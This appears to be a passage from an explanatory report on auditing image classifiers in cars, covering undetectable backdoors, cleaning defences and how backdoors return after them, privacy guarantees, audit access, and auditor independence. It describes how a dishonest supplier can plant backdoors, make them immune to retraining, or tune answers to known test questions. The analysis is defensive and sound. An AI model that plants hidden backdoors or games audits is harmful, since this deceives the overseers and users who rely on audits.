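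Their proof has a gap that matters for audits, because it shows only that an examiner can't distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with similar noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that nobody would naturally end up with such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector should pass the noisy copy, since it gives the same answers as the original. But a carmaker doesn't have to follow that standard, and could reject any model with noise that the supplier can't explain. The attack also changes the weights after training, so replaying the last part of training from a genuine saved version should expose it.

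Eggen and colleagues build their backdoor by strengthening a direction the network has already learned, so they don't need to add noise. They don't prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

| Result | Networks covered | Examiner's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: altered random numbers | One hidden layer of random weights | White-box | Proof, if sparse PCA or lattice problems are hard |
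| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a random first layer | White-box | Proof, even against unlimited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | White-box | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard, but only against a noisy copy |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers trained in the usual way | White-box | Conjecture |

Like the tricks that evade DFBScanner, all these attacks need a dishonest supplier, not just a dishonest labeller. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces. A roadside attacker would also struggle to use these attacks, because a valid signature depends on precise pixel values, which a camera filming a printed sign is unlikely to reproduce. Error-correcting codes could make the signature robust to small disturbances, but a change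 of distance or light alters every pixel.

The best remedy is training that an outsider can reproduce or verify, using random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. The examiner could provide them, or several computers could generate them jointly, so that they stay random if at least one computer follows the protocol. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that proving the training correct takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Verification also suits a supplier that only provides computing power better than one that chooses the data and designs the model. Even when the training is verified, poisoned data still produces a poisoned model.

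### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a client could remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random. To add 27 and 15, the user picks a random number, say 8, and uses the program to compute 27 + 8 = 35, 15 − 8 = 7, and 35 + 7 = 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1%, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

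The technique works because a sum can be split into other, random sums. Nobody knows how to split "is this a stop sign?" into questions about random images. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have proofs for cases where the correct answers closely follow certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Even for linear functions, their basic method can magnify small errors in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. They describe the work as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day protect real models.

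A simpler defence averages the model's answers over several copies of an image, each with random noise added. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this cancels alterations below a chosen size, but an attacker who knows that size can make a larger alteration. An attacker can also corrupt the answers for every image close to the target image, which makes the average wrong too.

Developers more often retrain the model briefly on clean data. When Choudhary and colleagues tried this with 1% of the training set, the attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for one road-sign network but stayed at or above 99% for two networks trained on everyday objects. In theory, a supplier can block this defence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method no longer changes it. An examiner with the weights would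 at least notice that retraining had no effect.

Even a large fall in an attack's success rate may not last. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, cleaned backdoored image classifiers with several leading methods, then retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images. These included some poisoned images, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The backdoors quickly returned. For two of the best cleaning methods, the attack success rate recovered by about 82% and 85% on average. Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same retraining, so the cleaned models must have kept some trace of theirs.

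Retraining a cleaned model on old recordings that still contain some poison could bring the backdoor back. In the experiments, only a model cleaned with real triggered images and correct labels stayed clean, so finding the trigger is still worth the effort even when a general repair seems to have worked.

If a backdoor survives the audit, monitoring the car as it drives can limit the harm. Software could compare the sign reader's output with a map and the speed of other traffic, and reject a reading of 100 km/h at a junction where the map shows a stop sign. This works whatever the trigger is, but it would fail at new roadworks that aren't on the map.

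### Why failed reconstructions do not prove privacy

An auditor can prove that a model leaks by carrying out a successful reconstruction, but a failed attempt shows only that a particular attack didn't work. The NegLS defence, for example, looked strong until Smith and colleagues tried a better attack, so an auditor with only the standard attack might have passed a model that had this defence.

An auditor who tries ten attacks and sees them all fail can't use the result to put a limit on the success rate of all possible attacks. If the ten had been picked at random from all possible attacks, the 95% upper limit would be about 26%. But the auditor didn't pick them at random, and some possible attacks haven't been invented yet.

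Time also helps the attacker more in model inversion than in poisoning. A carmaker that discovers a backdoor can send its cars a new model, but no update will reach weights that someone has already copied. The attacker can keep that copy for years and try each new attack as researchers publish it. An auditor can fairly report that certain attacks, with a stated level of access and amount of computing, recovered nothing by a given date.

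Differential privacy supports a stronger conclusion because its limit comes from the way the developer trained the model. The limit applies to every attack on the finished model, including future ones, however much computing power or outside information the attacker has.

The guarantee depends on several conditions that an auditor should check:

- The training code must work as intended, because a programming error can cancel the protection without affecting the model's accuracy.
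- The value of ε must be small and apply to each person, not just to each clip.
- The total must include every release. If a carmaker trains eight versions on the same person's recordings with ε = 1 each, the simplest accounting gives a total of 8, which is very weak protection. More careful accounting may give a lower total.

Even a sound privacy guarantee covers only what the model reveals about a person because that person's data was used to train it. It doesn't protect the original recordings on the carmaker's server or stop someone from applying a general pattern to an individual. If a model shows that workers at a certain factory drive home at 6 a.m., that reveals something about every worker there, including those who never shared their driving data.

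### Time, access and suppliers' secrets

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are unreliable for finding backdoors, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Queries also don't let an auditor examine a model separately from the software that filters its inputs and outputs. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper argues that auditors should have the model's weights and "outside-the-box" access, meaning the data, code, documents and results of internal tests.

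*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least query access. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work on any design and expose fewer secrets. The weights a supplier hands over may differ from those in the vehicle, as the YOLOv7 conversion flaw showed, so an auditor should test the finished car as well as search the weights for backdoors.

To protect a supplier's secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that the company under audit should not be able to watch or influence the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors do. Their proposals concern the most advanced general-purpose AI, but most would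 suit carmakers too.

Audits with more access take more time and money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more. A sign reader is much simpler than the systems they have in mind and should be cheaper to audit. But they don't consider the top two levels feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Until that level is feasible, a supplier could still hide a dataset or hand over a different model from the one it sells.

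### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding come with a list of the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. For a model that reads road signs, these conditions might include the hash of the weights, the type of camera, the country and whether the model's output controls the car's speed.

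Repeating a full audit for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the tests to the pace of change. Software can check every release automatically, auditors can return after a major change or an incident, and they can review things that change slowly, such as staff access, once or twice a year. But nobody has agreed on how large a change should invalidate an earlier result, and an automatic check may miss a new kind of trigger.

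### Who pays, and who sees the report

When a carmaker pays for its own audit, the auditor may soften a finding in the hope of being hired again, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They also recommend a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

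In some other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. Specialists in driving models might struggle to stay below such a limit, since few companies build these models. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund the audits instead. An insurer has a particular reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't yet recommend one.

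Honest audits can mislead if a company keeps some of the results secret. Suppose a model has a backdoor, and each of three laboratories has a 30% chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one reports a clean result is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A company that hired all three could mislead the public, without anyone lying, by publishing only the most favourable report.

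A rule that companies must disclose every audit they commission would prevent this. The public version could give the scope, access, date and conclusions, while regulators received the full report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown one way to make such summaries more credible: it read the complete version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the omissions from the published version were reasonable. A carmaker would still have good reason to withhold details of a backdoor until it had updated every affected car, so until then the public would have to rely on the auditor's judgement of how serious the backdoor was.
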